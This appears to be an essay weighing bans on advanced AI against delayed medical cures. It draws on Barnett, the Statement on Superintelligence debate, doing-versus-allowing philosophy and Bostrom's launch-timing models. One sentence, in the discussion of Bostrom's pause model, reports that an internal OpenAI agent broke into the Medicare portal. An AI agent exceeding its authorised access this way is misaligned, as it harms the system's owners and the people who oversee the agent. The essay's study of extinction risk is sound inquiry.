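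In 2023 Barnett put the chance of a legal halt that delays advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end, at between 10% and 50%. He objected mainly to the force needed to maintain such a halt. Any country that defied it could become enormously rich, perhaps richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments can't even get rid of tax havens, which offer countries a much smaller reward for refusing to cooperate. A lasting ban would therefore probably need a world government, and possibly wars against countries that refused to join.

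The falling cost of training makes enforcement harder every year. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban on chip production made computing eleven times as expensive, that rate of decline would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computing a developer needs. Barnett cites an estimate that in computer vision this amount halved about every nine months, a rate that would cut it roughly ten-thousandfold in a decade. Since better algorithms often come from small experiments and shared ideas, stopping them would mean policing "what is ordinarily considered free speech". Barnett concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades might require a "global police state", though he calls this conclusion uncertain. He illustrates such a state by quoting a scene by Bostrom in which every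 citizen wears a collar fitted with cameras and microphones.

This argument has weak points. Chips get cheaper only if somebody keeps improving them, and a ban on making them might prevent that. Inspectors can also find a data center more easily than they can find a researcher with a new idea. One reader of Barnett's essay replied that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism, in which case a ban would more likely fail than lead to oppression. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. Oppressive government is therefore common, but it doesn't follow that countries would adopt it to enforce an AI ban. The argument also has much less force against a short pause, on which Barnett was undecided.

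The dispute over enforcement resumed in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. One critic was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, was the primary author of America's AI Action Plan. This account of Ball's position comes from *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (Mowshowitz 2025), in which Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the statement and disagrees with Ball's position, recounts the exchange.

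Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, so the ban would need a worldwide enforcer, or in Mowshowitz's summary, a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, endorsed the objection and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had been a simple declaration that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition about safety because he couldn't see how existing research would proceed under it. A flat "never" can express a value without setting up an institution, but a condition requires somebody to decide when it has been met, and that person would have great power over research.

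The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a shared aim first and work out the methods later, and he doubted that the methods would look as Ball imagined. He also asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. This is a good question because, even if a ban is an act, it still has to be compared with the alternative. By Ball's own account, somebody will soon build superintelligence if nobody intervenes. An unchecked world body would be terrible, but a person who expects superintelligence to kill everyone should prefer it. Ball's position makes more sense if extinction is unlikely and tyranny is likely and hard to undo, so the dispute depends on those estimates.

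Other defenders of the statement denied that a ban needs an unchecked body. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that campaigners had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He has a point, because one country can protect its own children even if its neighbours don't, whereas a superintelligence built abroad could endanger everyone. Countries would therefore have to cooperate, but it doesn't follow that they would have to give unlimited power to a single organisation.

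Ball does take the dangers seriously. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that some form of superintelligence would very probably arrive within 20 years, and that the use of AI in bioweapons research was a real threat. He also said that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to impulses from the people. A reactive government fits the presumption in favour of liberty, but it offers little protection against a first disaster that nobody survives. Even on Ball's account, a statement with more than 32,000 signatures seems to count as an impulse from the people.

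### The harm principle

Supporters of restriction can accept the presumption in favour of liberty and still want a ban. Mill defended the presumption, but he also held that society may use force against a person to prevent harm to others. Feinberg later examined the limits of this harm principle at length in his work on criminal law. *Liberty, Presumption of* similarly accepts "enough probability" that an act would significantly harm someone else as sufficient cause to stop it. For example, police can take away a drunk driver's keys before the driver hits anyone.

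In a 2023 essay, Barnett asks for "a presumption in favor of innovation". The reader who doubted that a pause would lead to totalitarianism also objected to applying this presumption "even for predictably dangerous AI". Barnett himself calls human extinction a "credible risk", though he thinks the risk is small. A small chance of killing everyone is at least as serious as the dangers for which governments already license aircraft and power stations, so the presumption can't rule out every restriction on frontier AI, even for someone who shares Barnett's optimism.

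Barnett replies to the argument from danger in two ways. He doubts that a pause would do much to reduce the chance of AIs seizing power by violence, and he thinks the billions of lives AI could save would justify accepting the risk anyway. The first reply is compatible with the harm principle, because there is no point in using force that prevents nothing. The second is harder to reconcile with it. A driver who endangers pedestrians can't excuse himself by pointing out that his deliveries help even more people, unless the pedestrians have agreed to the risk or must bear it for some other reason.

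The harm principle also limits what supporters of a ban can demand. The Statement on Superintelligence lists economic obsolescence and loss of dignity among its concerns, alongside extinction. Mill thought that people who lose out to a competitor have no right to society's protection from that loss, so the principle would protect someone whom a model might kill, but not a translator whose clients switch to a chatbot. The principle also doesn't justify more force than the danger requires, so a ban would go too far if licences or compulsory insurance would make frontier AI safe enough. Barnett was sympathetic to both milder measures in 2023. People who expect the first serious failure to kill everyone will answer that insurance would be useless because no one would survive to make a claim.

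### Can a consequentialist object to force?

In the case against a ban, blocking other people's work counts as worse than declining to do the work oneself. Barnett's comments on this seem to conflict. He told the critic who asked what right AI laboratories had to risk 8 billion lives, in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he was a consequentialist and did not find the distinction between causing harm and merely allowing it "very compelling, especially in this context". But he wrote in the exchange about the surgeon, on the discussion site LessWrong, that the difference between "coercively preventing progress and passively not pursuing it" matters a lot. Both comments are his, since the LessWrong account links to his Twitter and Substack pages, and he has posted an identical comment about AI forecasts from both accounts.

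The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. The first is about causing and allowing harm, while the second is about coercion, and someone could care about coercion without caring whether a person acts or fails to act. But a consequentialist can't easily reconcile the statements this way, because they must judge coercion by its results too. Barnett's wording suggests a better way to reconcile them. He said the difference matters "for assigning blame and naming harm", which is compatible with thinking that only outcomes decide which policy is right. A consequentialist can favour blaming people who use force, because blame may discourage them.

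If that is what Barnett means, he can't use the difference to show that a ban needs a stronger justification than a laboratory's decision to slow down. If a five-year delay leads to a million deaths, it does so whether a government imposes it or every laboratory chooses it. He can still argue that a government-imposed delay brings further harms, such as surveillance, lost freedom and the risk of tyranny, which laboratories could avoid by slowing down voluntarily.

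## The view that the label should decide nothing

If only the results of a choice matter, it may be a waste of time to ask which option is the act. Some philosophers think this about harm of every kind, and some lawyers think it about governments in particular. Other people estimate how long everyone would live under each policy, without arguing the point.

### Two cousins in two bathtubs

In 1975 the American philosopher James Rachels attacked the doctrine of doing and allowing with a pair of stories. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels made the stories differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and he invited readers to agree that Jones behaves just as badly. He concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that if killings usually seem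 worse, the reason must be something else, such as the killer's motive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies. Scott Hill denies that the stories match, because Jones could choose between killing his cousin and letting him die, while Smith had no chance to merely let him die. Hill adds a third man who finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway, and thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones. Kamm imagines that killing one of the two men would bring the boy back to life, and thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. These intuitions are hard to rely on, since few people have settled opinions about such cases. Shelly Kagan objects without appealing to new intuitions. He argues that a feature can matter in some settings and not in others, so one pair of stories can't show that it never matters. Someone could construct an equally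 well-matched pair in which killing seemed far worse than letting die, and Rachels's reasoning would then prove both that killing is worse and that it isn't.

Quinn's reply, that the doctrine concerns justification and not blame, is the most useful one for AI. Smith and Jones have no justification, so both would fail even a low requirement. A fairer test would give each of them a good reason. Suppose Smith can save five other children only by drowning his cousin, and Jones can save five only by leaving his cousin to drown while he runs to them. Most people would let Jones go to the five but would not let Smith drown the boy.

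People on both sides of the AI debate have reasons of this kind, because they think lives depend on the outcome. Rachels's stories suggest that a company that let people die for money could be as wicked as one that killed them for money. But they leave open whether a laboratory needs a better reason to release a dangerous model than to leave a useful one unbuilt.

### Counting the alternatives

Bennett instead tried to define the distinction between doing and allowing exactly, and what he found seemed too trivial to matter. On his account, a person is positively relevant to a death (roughly, does it) if most of the ways she could have behaved would not have led to it. She is negatively relevant (roughly, allows it) if most of them would have. Someone who pours salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, because almost anything else she might have done would have spared it. Someone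 who leaves a slug in the path of a car is negatively relevant, because the slug would also have died if she had sung, sat down or gone home. It is hard to see why the number of these alternatives should make one death harder to justify than another.

Bennett could still explain why people think killing is worse than letting someone die. If almost every course of action avoids a death, avoiding it is usually easy, and causing a death that one could easily have avoided is worse than failing to prevent one when preventing it would have required a great sacrifice. On this view, killing is no worse than letting someone die when saving them is as easy as not killing them.

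Nobody can list every way a company or a legislature might behave, but the account gives fairly natural results for AI. Almost anything a laboratory might do, other than release a dangerous model, would leave the bystander alive. Likewise, if the laboratory was going to find a cure, almost anything a legislature might do, other than ban the work, would let the patient benefit. So releasing and banning are both positive, and each side is right to call the other's choice an act. But this doesn't strengthen either side's case, since all that matters morally is how great a burden it would have been to avoid the harm.

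Quinn objected to Bennett's account with two cases about a man called Henry. In one, dust will settle on a tiny circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill unless Henry moves. In the other, a motion detector will set off the bomb if Henry moves at all. The account implies that Henry is positively relevant to Bill's death if he sits still while the dust settles, and negatively relevant if he waves an arm at the detector. Most people would say the reverse. They would also allow Henry to keep still in the dust case if he had to do so to save five other people, but not to set off the detector for the same purpose.

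Bennett answered that keeping still is rarely the only way to produce a result, so people wrongly assume that anyone who keeps still is allowing things to happen. His case of the man sitting on someone's chest supports him. But if people ordinarily draw a different line from his, showing that his has no moral importance doesn't show that theirs has none. Quinn and Woollard both connect the ordinary distinction with a person's authority over his own body, which is much more likely to matter than the number of ways Henry could have moved.

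### Five people on each track

Thomson's trolley case seems to help those who would drop the distinction. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley towards the one person, although this means killing that person instead of letting five others die. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued from such cases that nobody has a reason to leave a threat alone just because of where it is already heading.

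Kamm answered by putting five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander could toss a coin. But he clearly must not turn the trolley from one group of five to the other. So if he may turn it towards a single person, that is because four more people survive, and despite his killing someone. Thomson changed her mind about the original case 22 years after publishing it. She argued that people who would not turn the trolley on themselves aren't entitled to turn it on a stranger. If that is right, Parfit can no longer use the case as his example.

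The distinction seems to matter even when one outcome is worse than the other. Foot described a judge whose only way to prevent a riot that will kill five people is to frame and kill an innocent man. As in the trolley case, the choice is between one death and five, yet Foot thought the judge must refuse. Saving many lives can outweigh the duty not to kill one person, but saving five doesn't always.

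Kamm's case is harder to apply to AI than to trolleys because it requires people to agree on which way the trolley is going. An opponent of restriction can say that development is already under way and that a ban would shift the deaths from bystanders to patients. A supporter of restriction can say that disease is already killing people and that a laboratory would shift the deaths from patients to bystanders. Each can claim to be the one not intervening, and which of them sounds right may depend on how someone describes the choice. Kamm has a good argument that the distinction matters, but it doesn't show which side benefits.

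### Can a government merely stand by?

Someone could accept all this about a bystander and still doubt that it applies to a state. The American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule raised this doubt in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005). Several recent studies had suggested that executions deter murder, and one estimate was that each execution prevented about 18 murders. Sunstein and Vermeule considered what would follow if such findings were true. Opponents of the death penalty could reply that a state kills the people it executes but merely fails to prevent the murders that executions would have deterred.

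Sunstein and Vermeule thought this reply misleading because a government is a special kind of moral agent. A private person can stay out of other people's affairs, but a government always has some policy on murder. It decides what to forbid, how severely to punish and how many police officers to hire, and each combination leads to a different number of deaths. A state without the death penalty has chosen one of these combinations, so it can't claim to have stayed out.

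The evidence about deterrence was weak. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the research couldn't show whether the death penalty raises the number of murders, lowers it or makes no difference. But the moral argument doesn't depend on those studies, and it applies naturally to AI. A government with no AI laws still enforces the contracts under which laboratories buy processors, keeps trespassers out of their data centres and decides whether people injured by a model can sue. Leaving the laboratories alone is therefore a policy too, and the government has to defend it against the alternatives. This is awkward both for anyone who thinks a state is blameless as long as it doesn't interfere and for supporters of a ban who would say the state had nothing to do with the patients' deaths.

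Carol Steiker, a professor of criminal law at Harvard, replied to Sunstein and Vermeule in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*. She accepted that governments have special duties, but denied that these duties make failing to deter a murder morally equivalent to carrying out an execution. The state intends to kill the person it executes, but it doesn't intend the murders it fails to prevent. An execution is also a punishment, so it can wrong the person executed by being more than he deserves. Steiker warned that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would also commit a state to other brutal punishments if they deterred enough crime.

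Much of this reply is weaker when applied to AI. If a government bans a model and patients die, or permits it and bystanders die, the deaths are side effects either way, so Steiker's contrast between purposeful and other killing can't separate the two policies. Her point about unjust punishment does still apply. If a government imprisons a researcher for running a harmless experiment, it treats that person unjustly on purpose, and this is unfair even though inaction would also have been a policy. Her warning about brutal punishments applies too. If failing to prevent a death were always as bad as causing one, a state would have to adopt any form of surveillance that saved more lives than it took.

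The argument also applies only to governments. A laboratory that decides not to train a model has no general responsibility for public health, and is much closer to a private person who chooses not to get involved.

### The duty to protect life

Human rights law is partly consistent with Sunstein and Vermeule's view. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, forbids states to take life arbitrarily and also requires them to protect the right to life by law. Lawyers call these the duty to respect life and the duty to protect it. So a state can break the law even if none of its officials harmed anyone.

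The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a similar treaty, set limits on the duty to protect in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher became obsessed with a pupil, wounded him and shot his father dead. The court held that authorities break their duty if they knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to particular people and failed to take reasonable steps against it. But the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, and the court found that the British police had not broken their duty. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the court applied the duty to a dangerous activity. A methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul had killed 39 people, two years after experts warned of the danger. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life.

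A frontier laboratory resembles the rubbish tip more than the teacher, because the danger comes from an activity the state could have regulated. However, the danger is less certain than that of methane, which engineers understand, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to address this uncertainty with the precautionary principle. They argue that the principle is part of general international law, and that states therefore have a positive obligation under the right to life to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They concede that scientists disagree about the probability, and that most of the experts who give warnings don't call it high, but they think uncertainty doesn't justify waiting when the harm would be irreversible. They also complain that existing laws deal with lesser dangers, such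 as breaches of privacy, and that even the European Union's AI Act does not directly address extinction.

Even if Druzin and colleagues are right about the law, an obligation to regulate is not an obligation to ban, and a state might satisfy it by requiring safety tests. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle, and Sunstein has long objected that it forbids both action and inaction, because both carry risks. A patient waiting for a cure also has a right to life, and their death would be as irreversible as any other. Supporters of restriction can answer that humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction, but that answer relies on a comparison of outcomes that the right to life doesn't provide.

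Human rights law also distinguishes taking life from failing to protect it. A state may not kill people arbitrarily, even when doing so would be useful, but it need only take reasonable steps to stop others from killing them. This resembles Foot's ranking of negative duties above positive ones, except that a state owes its people far more protection than a passer-by does. The law therefore requires a government to justify inaction, but not to the same standard as killing.

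### Bostrom's simplest calculation

The most direct way to choose a policy without the label is to compare how long people would live under each one. Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, does this in his paper on the timing of superintelligence. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He denies that leaving superintelligence unbuilt is safe, because about 170,000 people die every day.

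His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. It takes four steps.

1. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference.
2. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year. If that rate never rose with age, a person could expect to live 1 ÷ 0.0007 more years, or about 1,400.
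3. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Call the probability of this x. The average person's remaining life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
4. Launching is better than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. That means 1 − x must be greater than 1/35, so x must be below about 97.1%.

One critic has described Bostrom's paper as accepting a 96% chance of catastrophe. The paper doesn't give 96% as a cut-off, but launching at that risk would raise life expectancy, because the break-even point is 97.1%. This doesn't show that the risk is acceptable, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

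The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. He admitted in an online discussion of the paper that he had picked this number somewhat arbitrarily. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching would be better only if (1 − x) × 60 were greater than 40, so the cut-off would fall to 33.3%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the cut-off would rise to 66.7%. With 1,400 years and the same improvement in quality, the cut-off would be 98.6%.

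The calculation contains no term for who causes a death. Someone killed by a superintelligence counts as much as someone who dies of cancer because nobody built one, whether people call the cancer death a harm or a consequence of waiting.

### When waiting is worth it

Few people want to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the risk while everyone waits. Waiting a year has a price, because about one person in 40 dies before the launch. It also has two benefits, a lower risk for those who survive and a year of ordinary life. Waiting remains worthwhile as long as the current risk is greater than

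(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which the risk is falling. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, it takes 9.4 years to get down to this level. Starting from 20%, it takes eight months. Below 19%, people should launch immediately if all they want is the longest average life.

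This rule is far more cautious than the 97% cut-off, but it still allows a nearly one-in-five chance of killing everybody. Bostrom then changes what counts as a good outcome. The table gives the best waiting times when safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| What the calculation counts | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
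| Later years count for less (3% a year) | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth less than the last | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

The bottom row takes into account that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss for the chance to double the time they have left. If the risk starts at 50%, people in this version launch when it has fallen to 20.6%.

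These adjustments move the launch date by only a few years when safety research is going well, but they can change whether to launch at all when it is making no progress. If the risk stays at 50% and people count only years of life, they should launch at once. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, 40 years of life expectancy shrink to the equivalent of about 18, and 1,400 years shrink to about 33. The highest risk worth accepting then falls from 97% to about 44%, so they should never launch. If life after launch would also be twice as good, the answer returns to launching at once. The three answers assume the same risk from AI and differ only in how much people value distant years and how pleasant they expect those years to be.

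A more detailed model separates the time before a suitable system exists from a pause between building it and releasing it. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, then slow down when they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, falling by 5% a year until the system exists. The risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year and much more slowly after that. The best pause before release is 1.3 years. If people could also shorten the first five years, the best plan, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip them entirely and still pause for 1.3 years before release.

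The advice depends on the 70% figure, which is assumed, not measured. If studying the finished system taught researchers little, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it. There would also be less reason if a system could do serious damage before anyone decided to release it, as OpenAI's internal agent did on a small scale when it broke into the Medicare portal.

Like Barnett, Bostrom can prefer voluntary restraint to government restriction because of their effects. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer chooses it, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long or to move the work into the military, and that a worldwide ban might become permanent. These objections would no longer apply if a government could show that its ban would be short and well run.

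### Other ways to live longer

Several critics object that the paper overlooks other ways to live longer. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing within a few decades, many people now alive could wait for a much safer superintelligence instead of having to choose between a gamble and certain death at about 80.

Bostrom does consider this. When he supposes that death rates fall to one in 1,400 a year as soon as the system exists, the best pause in the five-year scenario rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a starting risk of 50%, and from 5 years to 13.6 at 95%. If people discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%, the best pause at a 95% starting risk would be 29.4 years. He adds that if people became confident of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

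He considers the alternative but never estimates how likely it is, although he models the progress of safety research in eight scenarios. This is a serious omission, because a breakthrough might change the best date by decades. In the online discussion, he answered that progress against ageing has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he gave as another reason to pause late. He also thought there was a fair chance that freezing the dead for later revival already works, but noted that almost nobody signs up for it. These remarks make a breakthrough sound unlikely.

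### Whose lives count

Another objection is that the paper favours the old and the sick. The main calculations use an average person with 40 years left to live, but Bostrom agrees that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Under his threshold formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with five years left should want to launch now, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. If policy gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as many theories of welfare do, the best overall launch date moves earlier.

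The model is sound on this point, since dying people do have less to lose. But an early launch would expose a healthy child to a risk that makes sense mainly for somebody else. Older people may not want an early launch either, even if it is the best choice for them under the model. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, writes at 58 that he worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before he is 65, and he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom allows for such attitudes. An old person may care more about a grandchild than about his own chances, although young people also have parents and grandparents they want to save.

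The paper's most important restriction is that it considers only people alive now. In the discussion beneath it, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their lives. For example, they want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard this view as the whole truth about ethics and was working out what one part of that truth implies.

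A small sacrifice for future people lengthens the wait considerably. Another reader recalculated the waiting times assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Bostrom himself had argued in 2003 that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more.

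Comparing outcomes still requires people to agree on whose lives count and on the probabilities. Barnett thinks the risk is small, and with a starting risk of 5%, launching now is the best choice in every row of the table. Yudkowsky and Soares think that rushing would kill everyone, and on that assumption, if safety research were slow, the best choice under the same formulas would be to wait for decades. With a shared method, they would at least see that they disagree about the risk and not about the arithmetic.

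People may also be unable to leave the label out even when they try. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then no different from certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that bargain. Bostrom replied that it would leave people with very unequal lives, and that there may be reasons to regard killing a random group of people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the results were the same. Those reasons would be very hard to state without distinguishing doing harm from allowing it.

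## Whether a ban that delays cures does harm

Bostrom's calculation leaves out who is to blame for a death, but two people discussing his paper on LessWrong in 2026 disagreed about whether a government that delays a cure harms the patients who die waiting for it. One of them, Barnett, wants faster AI mainly for the sake of people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) names faster medical progress first among the benefits he expects. The other commenter accepted that heavy regulation might lead to deaths but objected to calling this a harm.

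### The surgeon and the retired scientist

Barnett wrote that if he got cancer and someone prevented the development of a cure until it was too late, that person would have harmed him. Calling the cure a "foregone benefit" would make no difference to him, because he would still be dead. The other commenter replied that a patient can sue a factory whose carcinogen gave him cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before discovering the cure, or an agency that refused the scientist a grant. The commenter said the patient may be right to feel angry with the scientist or the agency, but neither has harmed him.

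Barnett compared a ban that delays cures to holding a surgeon at gunpoint. A gunman who stops a life-saving operation harms the patient, and in Barnett's view a government also harms patients when it uses force to stop AI companies from speeding up medicine.

His opponent agreed about the gunman but denied that force explains the harm. A surgeon who walks out mid-operation also harms the patient, though nobody forced him to leave. And forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people he or she might have cured.

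The surgeon who walks out is a poor example because he has already cut the patient open and leaves behind a wound he made. The retired scientist is a better one, but her case differs from the gunman's in several ways. In the gunman's case, the surgeon has a particular patient on the table and an operation that will probably work, while the scientist hasn't discovered anything yet. Suppose instead that the scientist has made the cure and is about to inject it when an intruder drags her out of the room. Most people would probably say that the intruder harmed the patient. If so, the important factor in the commenter's example is how close the cure was to being used, and an AI ban could block cures at any stage.

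Lawsuits are also weaker evidence than the commenter suggested. Governments are often immune from suits over their policies, so a patient's inability to sue one shows little about whether it harmed the patient. Some courts do allow people to sue over a blocked rescue. In *Soldano v O'Daniels* (1983), a man ran into a California bar and asked the bartender to call the police, or let him call, because someone across the street was in danger. The bartender refused, and a gunman killed that person. An appeals court held that the victim's child could take the bar's owner to trial. The bartender had no general duty to rescue anyone, but the court thought he might have had a duty not to interfere with someone who was trying to help.

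Barnett conceded that he couldn't sue policymakers whose rules led to billions of deaths, but said he would still oppose the rules. The commenter conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, but denied that the regulators would be responsible for it, since most people, if asked what killed a sick person, would name the disease. On this view, the phrase "grave harm" puts an unfair extra burden on supporters of regulation, because a policy that does harm needs a better justification than one that fails to prevent it. The commenter suggested "cost" instead, noting that Bostrom uses it. Using that word still treats fast development as the baseline, but doesn't accuse anyone of doing harm.

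The commenter is right about how the word works, and Andreessen's talk of murder works the same way. But the extra burden is unfair only if regulators do no harm, which is what the two were arguing about. Naming the disease as the cause of death doesn't settle that, just as recording that a child drowned doesn't show that a man who held back a rescuer did no harm.

The commenter also argued that patients have no legal or moral right to the fruits of scientists' labour, except for work already paid for with public funds. American law is at least as strict. In *Abigail Alliance v von Eschenbach* (2007), campaigners asked a federal appeals court to recognise a dying patient's right to obtain drugs that had passed only the first stage of human trials. The court refused by eight votes to two, even though those drugs existed and their makers might have supplied them. Morally, however, the commenter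 confuses a right to be helped with a right that nobody prevent the help. A drowning child may have no right to a particular stranger's help and still have a right that nobody hold the stranger back. Similarly, a patient who can't demand that a laboratory invent a cure might still object when a government forbids the laboratory to try.

### Who put the net there?

Philosophers have for decades used examples about safety nets to study such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of McMahan's, in which someone jumps from a burning building. A firefighter sets up a self-standing net underneath and leaves to help elsewhere. An enemy of the person who jumped then removes the net, and the person dies. Most people think the enemy has killed him. In another version, the firefighter moves the net himself to catch five other people, and this looks more like letting one person die.

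In McMahan's village case, a man has given his accountant full control of his money. He learns that, through a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away 10% of his income, which would save the lives of people in a remote, impoverished village. He phones to stop the payment, and the people die. Like Bennett's donor, he acts, but he seems to let them die rather than kill them.

McMahan explains these verdicts with three factors:

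- who provided the aid, the person removing it or somebody else;
- whether the aid sustains itself, as a self-standing net does, or needs more from its provider;
- whether the aid is already operating when someone removes it.

Under his test, a person who removes aid merely allows harm if he provided the aid himself and it either needs more from him or has not yet started to work. Otherwise he does harm. The man with the accountant merely allows harm, because he was going to provide the money and it hadn't reached anyone. So does the firefighter, because he provided the net and it hadn't yet caught anyone. The enemy does harm regardless of the other two factors, because he provided nothing.

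A laboratory that declines to build a model removes no aid, so it merely allows the patient's death. It also merely allows harm if it abandons a half-finished project, because the aid was its own and was not yet operating. Even if doctors already rely on the model, the laboratory can usually withdraw it without doing harm on this test, because a model that runs on the laboratory's servers needs its electricity and staff. But if a hospital runs its own copy without any help, the laboratory does harm by disabling it, because the aid is already operating and sustains itself.

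A government that withdraws a research grant is like the man with the accountant. The government allows harm rather than doing it, because the money was its own to give, the research needs further payments and no cure is in use yet. Cancelling the grant to fund more promising research would make little difference. In a similar hospital case, a doctor unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five new arrivals, and most people think the doctor lets the first patient die.

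A ban is different because the government did not provide the model. If the model counts as aid to the patient, a government that blocks it does harm. McMahan allows one person to act on behalf of another, which explains why a second firefighter may move a colleague's net. But a government can hardly claim to act on behalf of a laboratory whose work it forbids. It could claim that it helped provide the model through its courts, roads and universities. But if that were enough, almost everything in the country would count as aid the state had provided, and the test would excuse the state too easily.

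Kamm's account also counts against the ban, because the patient loses help that the laboratory, not the government, would have provided. Kamm adds that letting someone die is easier to justify partly because the agent would have to put up with interference to save them. But the government could leave the laboratory alone without giving the patient anything.

Samuel Rickless, another philosopher, reaches the opposite verdict. He classes every removal of a safety net as allowing harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks people judge the enemy harshly because of his malice and would judge the case differently without it. If a passer-by moved the net from one person to catch five, Rickless would say the passer-by let the one die. Legislators who ban a dangerous model are much more like this passer-by than like the enemy, since they bear the sick no ill will and are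 trying to protect other people.

Rickless makes an exception for a man standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck. Someone who opens the trapdoor kills him, because nothing was threatening him until it opened. This exception doesn't help opponents of a ban, because the cancer was already killing the patient. But Rickless has to explain away the strong intuition that the enemy who moved the net did more than let someone die. Malice can make an act more wicked without changing what kind of act it is, and the intuition seems to hold even if the enemy moved the net because it was in his way.

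### Accounts that put blocked rescues in a category of their own

The distinction between doing and allowing harm may be too narrow for these cases. Matthew Hanser adds a third category, preventing people from being saved, which he thinks is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. He thinks it is no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the person who takes away the resources the victim needs doesn't own them. A government that bans a laboratory's model therefore needs a better reason than one that cancels its own grant, even if the same number of patients die. Hanser's practical conclusions are close to McMahan's, though he would not say that the ban does harm.

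Timothy Hall calls his third category the denial of resources and gives ownership an even larger role in it. When someone denies a resource to a person who needs it, a great deal depends on who has a right to the resource, whereas who owns a river makes little difference to whether someone may push a stranger into it. Hall also thinks that the rules against ordinary harming come from personal rights that people have before any political order exists, while the rules about denying resources do not.

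If Hall is right, a legislature has more say over what companies may do with their models than over whether it may injure a patient. Property law already limits what owners may build and sell, and a ban could be one more such limit. But that limit could be unfair, so passing a ban doesn't show that it was justified. Hall's account also makes the LessWrong commenter's exception for publicly funded research important, because patients have some claim to a cure that taxpayers have already paid for. A government that suppressed the results would be harder to defend than one that stopped funding future work.

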